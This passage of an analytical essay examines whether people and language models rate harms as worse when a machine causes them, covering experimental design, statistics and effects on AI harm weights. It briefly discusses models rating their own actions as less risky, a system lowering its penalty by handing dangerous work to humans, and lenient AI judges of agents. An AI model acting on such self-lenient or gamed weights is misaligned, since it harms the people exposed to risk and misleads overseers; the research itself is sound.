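Varying whether the victim finds out who made the decision would also help. A woman who never learns whether a manager or an algorithm rejected her can't feel more insulted by one than by the other. If the gap in ratings disappears when she doesn't know, raters were probably thinking of her feelings, which is a legitimate reason to rate the harm higher. If the gap remains, raters may believe that contempt harms people who never discover it, or their disapproval of the manager may be affecting the rating.

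### Whether the numbers mean the same thing

People may also give different numbers without holding different opinions. In 1991, the psychologist Monica Biernat and her colleagues called one version of this problem shifting standards. When people judge a member of a group on a scale with worded labels, they tend to compare that person with their expectations of the group. Someone who is "tall for a woman" may be shorter than someone who is "average for a man". When Biernat's team asked about the finances of various men and women, raters estimated higher earnings in dollars for the men but did not rate the men as more financially successful.

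Harm scales use worded labels too. If people expect driverless cars to cause only small bumps, they may rate a broken leg "extremely harmful" when a driverless car causes it but "quite harmful" when a driver does. The gap would then come from what each group of raters is comparing the injury with. Shifting standards can also hide a gap. If raters think one agent's harm is worse but also expect worse from that agent, the two effects may cancel out in the averages.

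Even if this objection is right and the ratings change because people read the labels differently, the ratings still reflect something other than severity. But the change then doesn't show that people believe the machine's victim is worse off.

Let *S* be how severe a rater privately thinks an injury is. The number that the rater writes down is roughly

rating = *a* + *b* × *S* + random error

where *a* is the starting point and *b* is how many points on the scale each extra bit of severity is worth. If *a* and *b* differ between machines and humans, ratings will differ even when *S* is the same. A single question can't separate a change in *a* from a change in *S*.

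If researchers ask several questions about the same injury, they can test whether each question relates to the others in the same way for both agents. *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* similarly examines whether the properties of a stereotype questionnaire's scales depend on which social group people are rating. If people give the same answers about pain, recovery time and lost income for the driver and the car, but different answers to "how harmful was it?", the wording of that one question is probably responsible. But if all the answers shift together, researchers can't use this kind of test to tell whether people are using the scale differently or actually hold a different opinion.

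Units that mean the same for everyone avoid much of the trouble. Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges awarded dollars, and Huang and colleagues' respondents traded deaths against deaths. A study of broken legs could ask how many people would have to break a leg on an icy pavement for that to be as bad as the accident. Answers of "one" for the driver and "two" for the driverless car would be much clearer than ratings of 5.0 and 5.4. Common units don't remove every influence, since awards of money can still include some punishment.

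Showing both versions to each rater would help too. If researchers randomise which story comes first, they can also use the first ratings to compare separate groups. A gap in the first ratings that disappears once people see both stories suggests that the groups were using the scale differently, though it could also mean that people wanted to look consistent. To find out how much the wish to look consistent matters, researchers could tell a random half of the raters what the study is about and see whether their answers differ from the other half's.

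### Injury and agent in one equation

A study that varies the injury as well as the agent can show whether people add something to every rating of a machine or actually rank injuries differently. Let *I* be 0 for a bruise and 1 for a broken leg, and let *M* be 0 for a human and 1 for a machine. The usual model is

rating = *α* + *βI* + *γM* + *δIM* + error

Suppose the four average ratings are as follows. The numbers are invented.

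| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Broken leg | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Each coefficient can be read off the table:

- *α* = 2.0 is the average rating of a bruise that a human causes.
- *β* = 3.0 is how much worse people rate a broken leg than a bruise when a human is the agent.
- *γ* = 0.4 is the agent-type effect for the bruise.
- *δ* = 0.5 is how much larger the agent-type effect is for the broken leg, where it comes to *γ* + *δ* = 0.9.

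If the researchers randomly assign both injury and agent, these are the causal effects of the wording on the ratings. They are effects on what people think about the injury only if raters picture the same event and use the scale in the same way.

When *δ* is zero, people add the same amount to every machine rating, so the gap between the ratings for a bruise and a broken leg is the same for both agents. Otherwise, the gap depends on the agent, and here it is 3.0 points for a human and 3.5 for a machine. This is a more serious problem than a constant shift for anyone who wants to know how much worse one injury is than another.

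The limits of a rating scale can also produce an interaction. If people rate the worst injuries a 7 when a human causes them, they can't go above 7 when a machine does, and *δ* will look negative even if they think the machine-caused injuries are worse. Researchers should therefore avoid designs that rely on injuries so slight or so terrible that nearly everyone picks the same number.

The equation measures how much the agent changes the ratings, but it can't establish why *γ* or *δ* differs from zero. Whether the change is a distortion depends on the objections above.

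### Why controlling for intent can mislead

Raters judge intent after reading about the agent, so the agent has already affected their answers. If adding perceived intent to the equation shrinks *γ*, this therefore doesn't show that intent accounts for the gap, or that what is left is the effect of the agent alone. Hidalgo and colleagues' "heroic assumption" concerned the same difficulty.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows how badly this can go wrong. In its experiment, 1,205 Americans read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado Supreme Court judge. A random subset also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. After reading the biography, participants also judged how liberal or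 conservative she was, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how far each participant was from her politically.

When Montgomery and colleagues controlled for that distance, the effect of the endorsement fell to −0.06 and was no longer significant. Among people who put themselves close to the judge, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points, but this compared different kinds of people. The endorsement had made her look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about Trump were more conservative to begin with than those who felt close to her without it.

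The same thing can happen with intent. Suppose half the raters in a hiring study are strict and half are lenient. Strict raters rate the harm of an unfair rejection 6 and lenient raters rate it 4, whether a recruiter or an algorithm made the decision. Both versions average 5, so agent type has no effect. Strict raters think the recruiter meant to discriminate, lenient raters don't, and nobody thinks the algorithm did.

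If we compare only the raters who saw no intent, we keep everyone in the algorithm's group, with an average rating of 5, but only the lenient raters in the recruiter's group, with an average of 4. The algorithm then appears to do one point more harm, although neither the agent nor intent affected anyone's rating.

The bias can go in either direction and be any size, so some explanations in this field call for caution. In Liu and colleagues' study, students accepted the risk of a self-driving taxi 0.73 points less than that of a human-driven one, and the gap fell to 0.49 once the researchers controlled for trust and negative feeling. When Bigman and colleagues controlled for attributed prejudice, a 12-point gap in outrage disappeared. Trust and prejudice may well be the right explanations, but the researchers didn't randomly assign either one, so we can't tell from these figures how much of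 the gap they explain.

Excluding participants can cause the same bias. Manoli and colleagues excluded 182 of 866 recruits from their second study, mostly or entirely for incomplete answers or failed checks, one of which asked whether the assistant was an AI or a human. The remaining participants included 183 who had read about the well-behaved AI and 149 who had read about the well-behaved human. If about equal numbers began each version, roughly 15% of the first group and 31% of the second were excluded, so the people who remained may no longer have been comparable. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals had either controlled for something the experiment could have changed or selected participants by it.

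A better way to study intent is to tell participants what the intent was. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, recommend giving some participants information about the possible mediator and withholding it from others. In a hiring study, one version could state that someone excluded women on purpose, another that a clerical error excluded them, and a third could leave the cause open. The gap between human and machine ratings in the clerical-error version is then an effect of agent type with intent held fixed. If that gap is much smaller than the one in the open version, assumptions about intent probably account for much of the larger gap.

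Stojilović and colleagues did something close to this for blame, and the difference in blame between the car and the taxi driver disappeared. For the method to work, the added information should change only beliefs about intent, but a reader who learns that a driverless car deliberately hit someone will probably also imagine a very different car.

Attitudes to technology create a related problem when researchers want to know whether people who distrust machines show a larger agent-type effect. Asking about trust after the crash story lets the story influence the answer, but asking first may make people think about their distrust and change how they rate the crash. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, prove that without further assumptions, neither order can establish even whether the effect is larger or smaller among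 such people. They suggest randomising the order, then working out which conclusions hold under plausible assumptions. The bias may often be modest in practice. They cite one study in which the order made little difference and another in which asking just before the experiment gave results similar to asking in an earlier survey.

### How many raters a small effect needs

Many of these tests look for small differences, so they need a lot of people. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With two separate groups of equal size, the usual 5% threshold for significance and a power of 80%, the number of raters needed for each version is approximately

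*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the desired power. For a small agent-type effect of *d* = 0.2, this gives 15.68 / 0.04 = 392 raters per version, or 784 in all. Manoli and colleagues' software gave almost the same total, 787, for an effect of this size.

If the true effect is *d* = 0.2, a study with 175 raters per version, about as many as Hidalgo and colleagues had, has only about a 46% chance of detecting it. The estimated *d* would have to be at least 0.21 to reach significance, so every significant result would overestimate the effect.

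Testing whether the agent changes the difference in rated severity between two injuries is harder still. To detect an interaction *δ* of 0.2 standard deviations, a study with separate groups needs about 784 raters for each of the four versions, or 3,136 in total. Showing both agents to the same person reduces the number of raters needed. If each person's two ratings correlate at 0.6, about 157 raters can detect an agent-type effect of 0.2, compared with 784 split into separate groups.

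## What a model learns from ratings that depend on the agent

An agent-type effect can be too small for most studies to detect and still change what an AI system does. When a system weighs one harm against another, its choice depends on the ratio of their weights. If people rate injuries higher when a machine causes them, and rate discrimination lower, the two weights move in opposite directions and the ratio changes proportionally more than either weight.

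### How the mix of agents sets the exchange rate

Suppose researchers collect harm ratings from 0 to 1 for a physical injury and for a discriminatory refusal, such as turning down a loan applicant because of her ethnicity. The numbers below are invented, but the differences between the human and machine ratings go in the same directions as those Hidalgo and colleagues found for car accidents and several of their discrimination stories.

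| | Human agent | Machine agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Discriminatory refusal | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Refusal ÷ injury | 1.33 | 1.09 |

A designer could use these ratings directly as weights, assuming that 0.8 means twice as much harm as 0.4. A system trained on the human stories would then treat one refusal as equal to 1.33 injuries, and a system trained on the machine stories would treat it as equal to 1.09.

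Many collections could contain both kinds of story. If a share *p* of the stories about each harm have a machine as the agent, then

weight of a refusal ÷ weight of an injury = (0.80 − 0.06*p*) / (0.60 + 0.08*p*)

With equal numbers of human and machine stories, this comes to 1.20. Suppose the system can prevent either six injuries or five refusals. The human ratings total 4.00 for the refusals and 3.60 for the injuries, so the system prevents the refusals. The machine ratings total 3.70 for the refusals and 4.08 for the injuries, so it prevents the injuries. The decision flips once machine stories make up about 51% of the data. A team that added robot stories to its dataset could therefore reverse the decision even if no rater changed their mind about either harm.

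An agent-type effect changes the ratio between two harms' ratings even if it adds the same amount to both. For example, adding 0.08 to human ratings of 0.80 and 0.60 lowers the ratio from 1.33 to 1.29 (0.88 ÷ 0.68). The ratio stays the same only if both ratings change by the same proportion, such as 10%.

All this applies to a system that stores one weight for each kind of harm. A language model processes the whole story, so it can learn to answer 0.60 when a person causes the injury and 0.68 when a machine does. The mix of agents in the training stories then matters less, and the wording of the question matters more. If every training story is about a person, the ratings don't determine what the model should answer about a machine, so its answer will depend on the rest of its training text.

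### What the weights are for

Designers should choose ratings that suit the model's job. A chatbot that helps people judge how serious a colleague's behaviour was needs ratings of human conduct. If it learned from ratings of machine conduct, it would understate how harmful people consider discrimination by a person.

It's less obvious which ratings an AI system should use to guide its own conduct. It will often have to compare harms it might cause with harms that people might cause. If it weights its own harms by the machine ratings, which seems natural, and people's harms by the human ratings, it can improve its score by changing who does the harm. In the invented example, a delivery system that hands a dangerous route to a human driver lowers the weight of each injury from 0.68 to 0.60, even if just as many pedestrians get hurt. With loan applications the incentive is reversed, because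 a prejudiced refusal has a weight of 0.80 when a manager makes it and 0.74 when the system does.

The same thing happens when somebody uses the weights to decide whether to automate a job. Driverless cars that injure 100 people would score 68.0, and human drivers who injure 113 people would score 67.8. The system would select the human drivers, even though they injure 13 more people.

Although the agent in an AI incident is always a machine, agent type still matters for ranking incidents by severity if its effect on ratings differs between harms. For example, an incident with 11 injuries and another with 10 discriminatory refusals score 7.48 and 7.40 on the ratings for machine-caused harm, so the injuries rank first. On the ratings for human-caused harm, they score 6.60 and 8.00, so the refusals rank first.

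Some severity scales for AI systems also measure something other than harm. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses four language models to rate the conduct of AI agents from 0 to 5. Scores from 0 to 2 are for conduct that is safe, self-corrected or negligent, and scores from 3 to 5 are for intentional violations. This scale is a sensible way to find agents that knowingly break rules, but it would be a very misleading measure of harm. An agent that carelessly deleted a hospital's records could score no more than 2, while one that deliberately broke a minor rule would score at least 3.

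### Who the agents are in moral datasets

The best-known collections of moral judgements are almost entirely about people. Much of ETHICS, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, consists of everyday situations in the first person, including Reddit posts. Social Chemistry 101, from 2020, collects rules of thumb about how people should treat each other in ordinary situations. Delphi, a 2021 model that answered moral questions, learned from a larger collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combined material from several earlier datasets, including these two.

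Researchers still use these old datasets. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists ETHICS among the benchmarks for moral reasoning, and *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses Social Chemistry 101 as test data. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses Norm Bank scenarios, which the model has to label good, wrong or acceptable, and posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

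That forum is popular with researchers because it supplies real disputes and verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests four models on posts from the forum. But the verdicts assign blame to the poster, the other party, both, or neither, and don't measure severity.

Newer datasets are better at recording disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) pairs 1,618 real-world dilemmas with the distribution of people's judgements rather than a single verdict. Models matched people only where most people agreed. The distribution could also show opposite reactions to machines that cancel out in an average, but only if the dataset included a machine version of the same dilemma for comparison.

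When the agents being rated are AI systems, the raters are often AI systems too, as in the benchmark of constraint violations. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that models tend to judge the conduct of AI agents more leniently than people do. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. People failed it for having partly complied, while some of the model judges passed it. Nobody rated a human who did the same, so the models could be lenient towards machines in particular or lenient in general.

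A developer who wants weights for an AI system's conduct must therefore mostly choose between human judgements about humans and model judgements about machines. Developers have long used the first kind. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) uses a model of a particular group's norms to steer an artificial agent's behaviour. This avoids mixing human and machine agents in the data, but it assumes that people would have judged a machine in the same way as a human.

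### Driverless cars judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The most direct evidence of an agent-type effect in language models comes from Chu and colleagues, who gave crash stories to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated each new chat as a separate participant.

They began with the fatal crash of a semi-automated car from Liu and Du's experiment 2b, using Chinese prompts and aiming for 90 chats per version. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4's blame ratings averaged 9.01 for the automated system and its manufacturer and 8.30 for the human driver. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. GPT-4's gap of 0.71 points was somewhat larger than the half-point gap among the original Chinese participants, but its Cohen's *d* was almost four times as large (0.99 against 0.27) because GPT-4's answers varied much less between chats than people's answers vary between individuals. The chats show how consistent GPT-4's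 answers are, rather than providing 90 independent opinions, and other models may answer quite differently.

Chu and colleagues then measured harm ratings for the four car accidents from Hidalgo and colleagues, collecting 132 chats for each driver in each story. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action 0.08 more harmful on average than the human driver's (95% interval 0.04 to 0.12), about the same as the invented gap for injuries in the worked example. GPT-3.5's gap was 0.07. GPT-4 also rated the car's action 0.08 less morally right, while GPT-3.5 showed no clear difference in rightness.

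People had rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and more intentional than the human driver's. GPT-4 rated it as more harmful but less intentional, by 0.08 (interval 0.03 to 0.13). Both models often explained that a driverless car follows its programming and has no intentions. They also tended to hold the car less responsible than the driver, partly on the grounds that its developers and operators should share the responsibility. Greater perceived intent might explain why people rated the car's action as more harmful, but it can't explain why GPT-4 did.

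Other researchers have found this kind of mismatch in newer models, as the title *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) indicates. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) used stories about patients whose unhealthy behaviour had contributed to their illness. Models and people gave similar answers about whether a patient was responsible for the behaviour, but models without step-by-step reasoning held the patient less responsible than people did for the disease and for missing out on treatment. A developer who checks only that a model's harm ratings match people's could easily miss such differences.

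A model might also reproduce published results because its training text included them. To test this, Chu and colleagues wrote a new story in which another vehicle suddenly changes lane, and a driver or a fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. They gave the story to 259 Chinese participants and both models, and got these average blame ratings out of 10.

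| | Automated vehicle | Human driver | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 |

GPT-4's gap between blame for the automated vehicle and blame for the human driver was about twice as large as people's, because it blamed the driver much less than people did. It blamed the vehicle almost exactly as much. Describing this only as a bias against machines leaves out GPT-4's leniency toward the human driver.

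The new story is good evidence against simple copying, but it closely resembles an older one. It keeps the supermarket chain's vehicle, the cold and windy day, the swerve and the pedestrian on the sidewalk, and mainly replaces the falling tree with another vehicle. A model that had learned the general pattern from published work could apply it here. Chu and colleagues also asked only about blame, causal responsibility and negative feeling, so the harm result comes only from the four older stories.

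### Evidence from newer models

Chu and colleagues tested the two models in 2023, and several generations have since replaced both. No one seems to have repeated their comparison of drivers and driverless cars on models from 2025 or 2026. The trend between the two models doesn't help much to predict what newer models would do. The more capable GPT-4 showed the effect more consistently, but *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* found the opposite trend for another irrelevant influence. In that study, adding emotion shifted ratings of moral acceptability by up to about 1.2 points out of 7, and more capable models were less susceptible.

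Newer models treat humans and machines differently in related tasks. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether eight models would rather delegate a decision to a human expert or an algorithm, and found their biases inconsistent. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models changed their assessment of an identical text depending on who had supposedly written it, and that they generally trusted humans more than they trusted other AI systems.

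The distinction between a model's own actions and everyone else's may matter more. *Language Models Aren't Safe* compares how ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, rate an answer when it is presented neutrally and when it appears to be their own. The models gave lower risk ratings to actions they had apparently generated themselves. For a system that uses its own severity ratings to guide its actions, this is a worse problem than harshness towards driverless cars, because it makes the system too lenient about the harms it is about to cause.

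Swapping one person for another also changes models' moral judgements. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), eight of ten models showed a significant gender asymmetry in at least one of two studies. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that judgements shifted in models from six families when only the gender or the pronoun changed. Models that respond differently to "he" and "she" probably also respond differently, at least sometimes, to "driver" and "driverless car", but these results don't show in which direction.

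A model can also respond too little to a change in the scenario. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of moral scenarios by altering a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two alike. The models were fairly weak ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but the result is a reason to interpret null effects carefully. If a model gives a driver and a driverless car the same harm rating, it may be rating the injury regardless of who caused it, or it may just be insensitive to small changes in a familiar story. Researchers can tell the two apart by also changing the injury, which should change the rating if the model is sensitive to such edits.

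The Zurich page suggests asking a model twice, once with the source named and once without. The same check would work for harm. A developer could ask about the same injury three times, naming a human, a machine or nobody as the cause, and see which two answers agree. The check is easy enough to run on every new model.

### Whose standards the system should follow

People judge humans and machines differently, but that doesn't settle which judgements an AI system should learn. Kneer (2025), in *Seminar: Value Forks*, uses the term "value fork" for cases where we want an artificial agent to act on different moral values from a human in the same situation. His example is a dilemma where we might want a person to follow certain moral rules but an AI system to do the most good overall.

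Experiments don't always find that people favour maximising welfare more for machines than for humans. According to Chen and Xie's summary of *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (Kneer and Viehoff, 2025), people were more likely to want an AI system than a human to put fairness ahead of total welfare when allocating scarce resources. Chen and Xie also cite an experiment by Chu and Liu with the opposite pattern. More participants thought a robot should use one person as an instrument to save several than thought a human should. So a designer can't cover these cases with a general rule that machines ought to maximise welfare.

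Ratings also depend on the agent when the decision is about money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 people on language models that act on someone's behalf. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to split a sum and the other has to accept it. Participants judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when a language model made them than when a human did, including every split that favoured the player deciding. But they judged rejecting someone else's offer equally appropriate for a model and a human.

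These differences concern how an agent should act, not how severe a harm is, so a developer who infers severity weights from such choices can get them wrong. If people tell the AI system to accept more deaths for the sake of equal treatment, a choice model will give death less weight relative to unfairness when a machine is in charge, even though people were stating a norm for machines and not judging death to be less bad.

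In Chen and Xie's experiment, people's answers also depended on whether the text mentioned who had made the machine. The 1,002 participants judged whether diverting the runaway mine train was permissible and whether the agent should do it.

| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Repair robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
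| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the robot scored equally on permissibility, and the 5.6-point difference on what they should do was not significant. This doesn't show that people hold them to the same standard, because with about 250 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of up to roughly 8 points in permissibility. Chen and Xie also mention Kneer and Viehoff's view that a fork is unlikely in dilemmas of this kind, where most people favour saving the larger number anyway.

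Mentioning the engineers made people stricter, though the evidence is moderate. Permissibility was significantly lower for the programmed robot than for the robot with no mention of engineers (*p* = 0.029). It was also lower for the engineers, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053). The drop in "should" answers was clearer. Compared with the robot alone, they fell by 10.4 points for the programmed robot (*p* = 0.008) and 13.4 for the engineers (*p* = 0.001). Neither differed significantly from the repairman on this question.

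Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a tragic choice once but object to engineers making it a rule for every future case, or they may object to giving such a decision to a machine at all. Some written answers fit the second explanation. For about 8% of participants who judged the robot, the main objection or part of it was that robots lack moral agency. This rose to 12% when the text said that engineers had programmed the robot. Familiarity with AI made no detectable difference to the answers.

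Every real AI system has makers, so the version that mentions them is arguably more realistic. If a developer builds a system to match people's judgements about "a robot", people could object once they remember that somebody designed it to behave that way. But Chen and Xie's text didn't specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. Most current systems learn from data, and people might be less strict about behaviour that no engineer explicitly programmed.

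Holding machines to our own standards would avoid the choice between these versions. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) discusses one such proposal, to build artificial moral agents that follow the same moral standards as people and are held accountable when they don't. It points out that even if somebody built such agents, they might not end up with our values.

### Removing the agent, keeping it, or asking two questions

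The simplest response to an agent-type effect is to remove it from the weights. A designer can fit a regression with an agent term and then compute every weight for the same agent. An injury then has the same weight whether the system, a robot or a person causes it, so the system can't lower its penalty by having another agent cause the harm.

This makes the weights consistent, but they may still be wrong because the designer has to pick the agent. In the worked example, the exchange rate is 1.33 if every rating is for a human agent and 1.09 if every rating is for a machine. Averaging the two gives 1.20, which would be correct only by luck. The ratings for a human agent are a questionable baseline, since a loan refusal may score 0.80 partly because raters are angry at a prejudiced manager. Stories with no agent would help for some harms, such as a leg broken by a rockfall, but discrimination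 requires an agent, so it has no neutral version.

One argument for keeping the agent term is that value learning should learn what people value. If people think it over and still judge that contempt from a human manager makes a refusal more harmful, a designer who deletes the difference replaces their judgment with his own. The argument is strongest when changing the agent also changes something real about the case and raters know the relevant facts. It is weak for accidents, where the difference in ratings may come from distrust of an unfamiliar technology and could fade in a few years.

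But weights that depend on the agent also let an organization lower an incident's severity by changing who it names as the agent. Suppose a manager at a bank approves whatever an algorithm recommends. If the bank describes a discriminatory loan refusal as the algorithm's decision, the severity falls from 0.80 to 0.74, even though the applicant is still refused the loan. A weight that someone can lower this way isn't much use for ranking incidents. The designer could insist on a fixed definition of the agent, but that definition is hardest to write for decisions that involve both humans and machines.

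The alternative is to learn severity and permissibility from separate questions. Raters would say how badly off the victim is, and separately which agents may do what. The system would then choose, from the actions it is permitted to take, the one with the lowest value of

*s*<sub>1</sub>*N*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*N*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of harms of the first kind that the action is expected to cause and *s*<sub>1</sub> is the severity of each one. The agent affects which actions are on the list but not the severities. A hospital's AI system might be allowed to recommend an operation and not to order one, while a patient's death would count the same in both cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing moral reasoning in AI, draws a related line between values, meaning broad preferences and priorities, and norms, which determine how those values apply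 in a particular case. It argues that learning the values alone isn't enough to reach a moral judgement.

Separate questions fit the evidence better than either of the other options, since people's objections to machine decisions often don't carry over to their other ratings. The main objection to using separate questions is that permissibility depends on severity. When Bigman and Gray offered people a machine that succeeded much more often than the doctor, most chose the machine. A system that had learned "machines may not decide" from cases with equal success rates would therefore refuse when people would want it to act. The rule has to take the stakes into account, but then any error in the severity weights also affects what is permitted.

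Asking for harm and condemnation ratings separately also doesn't guarantee that they will be independent. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the language model Qwen3 rated moral stories for both, and the two ratings rose together. When researchers steered the model towards disgust, its condemnation ratings increased, and the link with harm remained. That link may be reasonable, since more harmful acts are usually worse, but it means a severity rating could still reflect some disapproval of the agent.

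There are signs that models represent harm partly independently of moral judgement. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of situations in which the same harm falls either on someone else, which makes it a moral matter, or on the person who acts, which makes it a matter of prudence. Neurons that the researchers had selected for responding to moral differences responded more to the harm, whoever suffered it, than to morality as such. The models still represented whether a situation was moral or prudential. These pairs vary who suffers the harm but not who causes it. Comparing a story about a human driver with one about a driverless car would test whether the model's internal response to the same injury, such as a broken leg, stays the same when the agent changes. A developer could use the result to decide whether the model's severity ratings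 need correcting.
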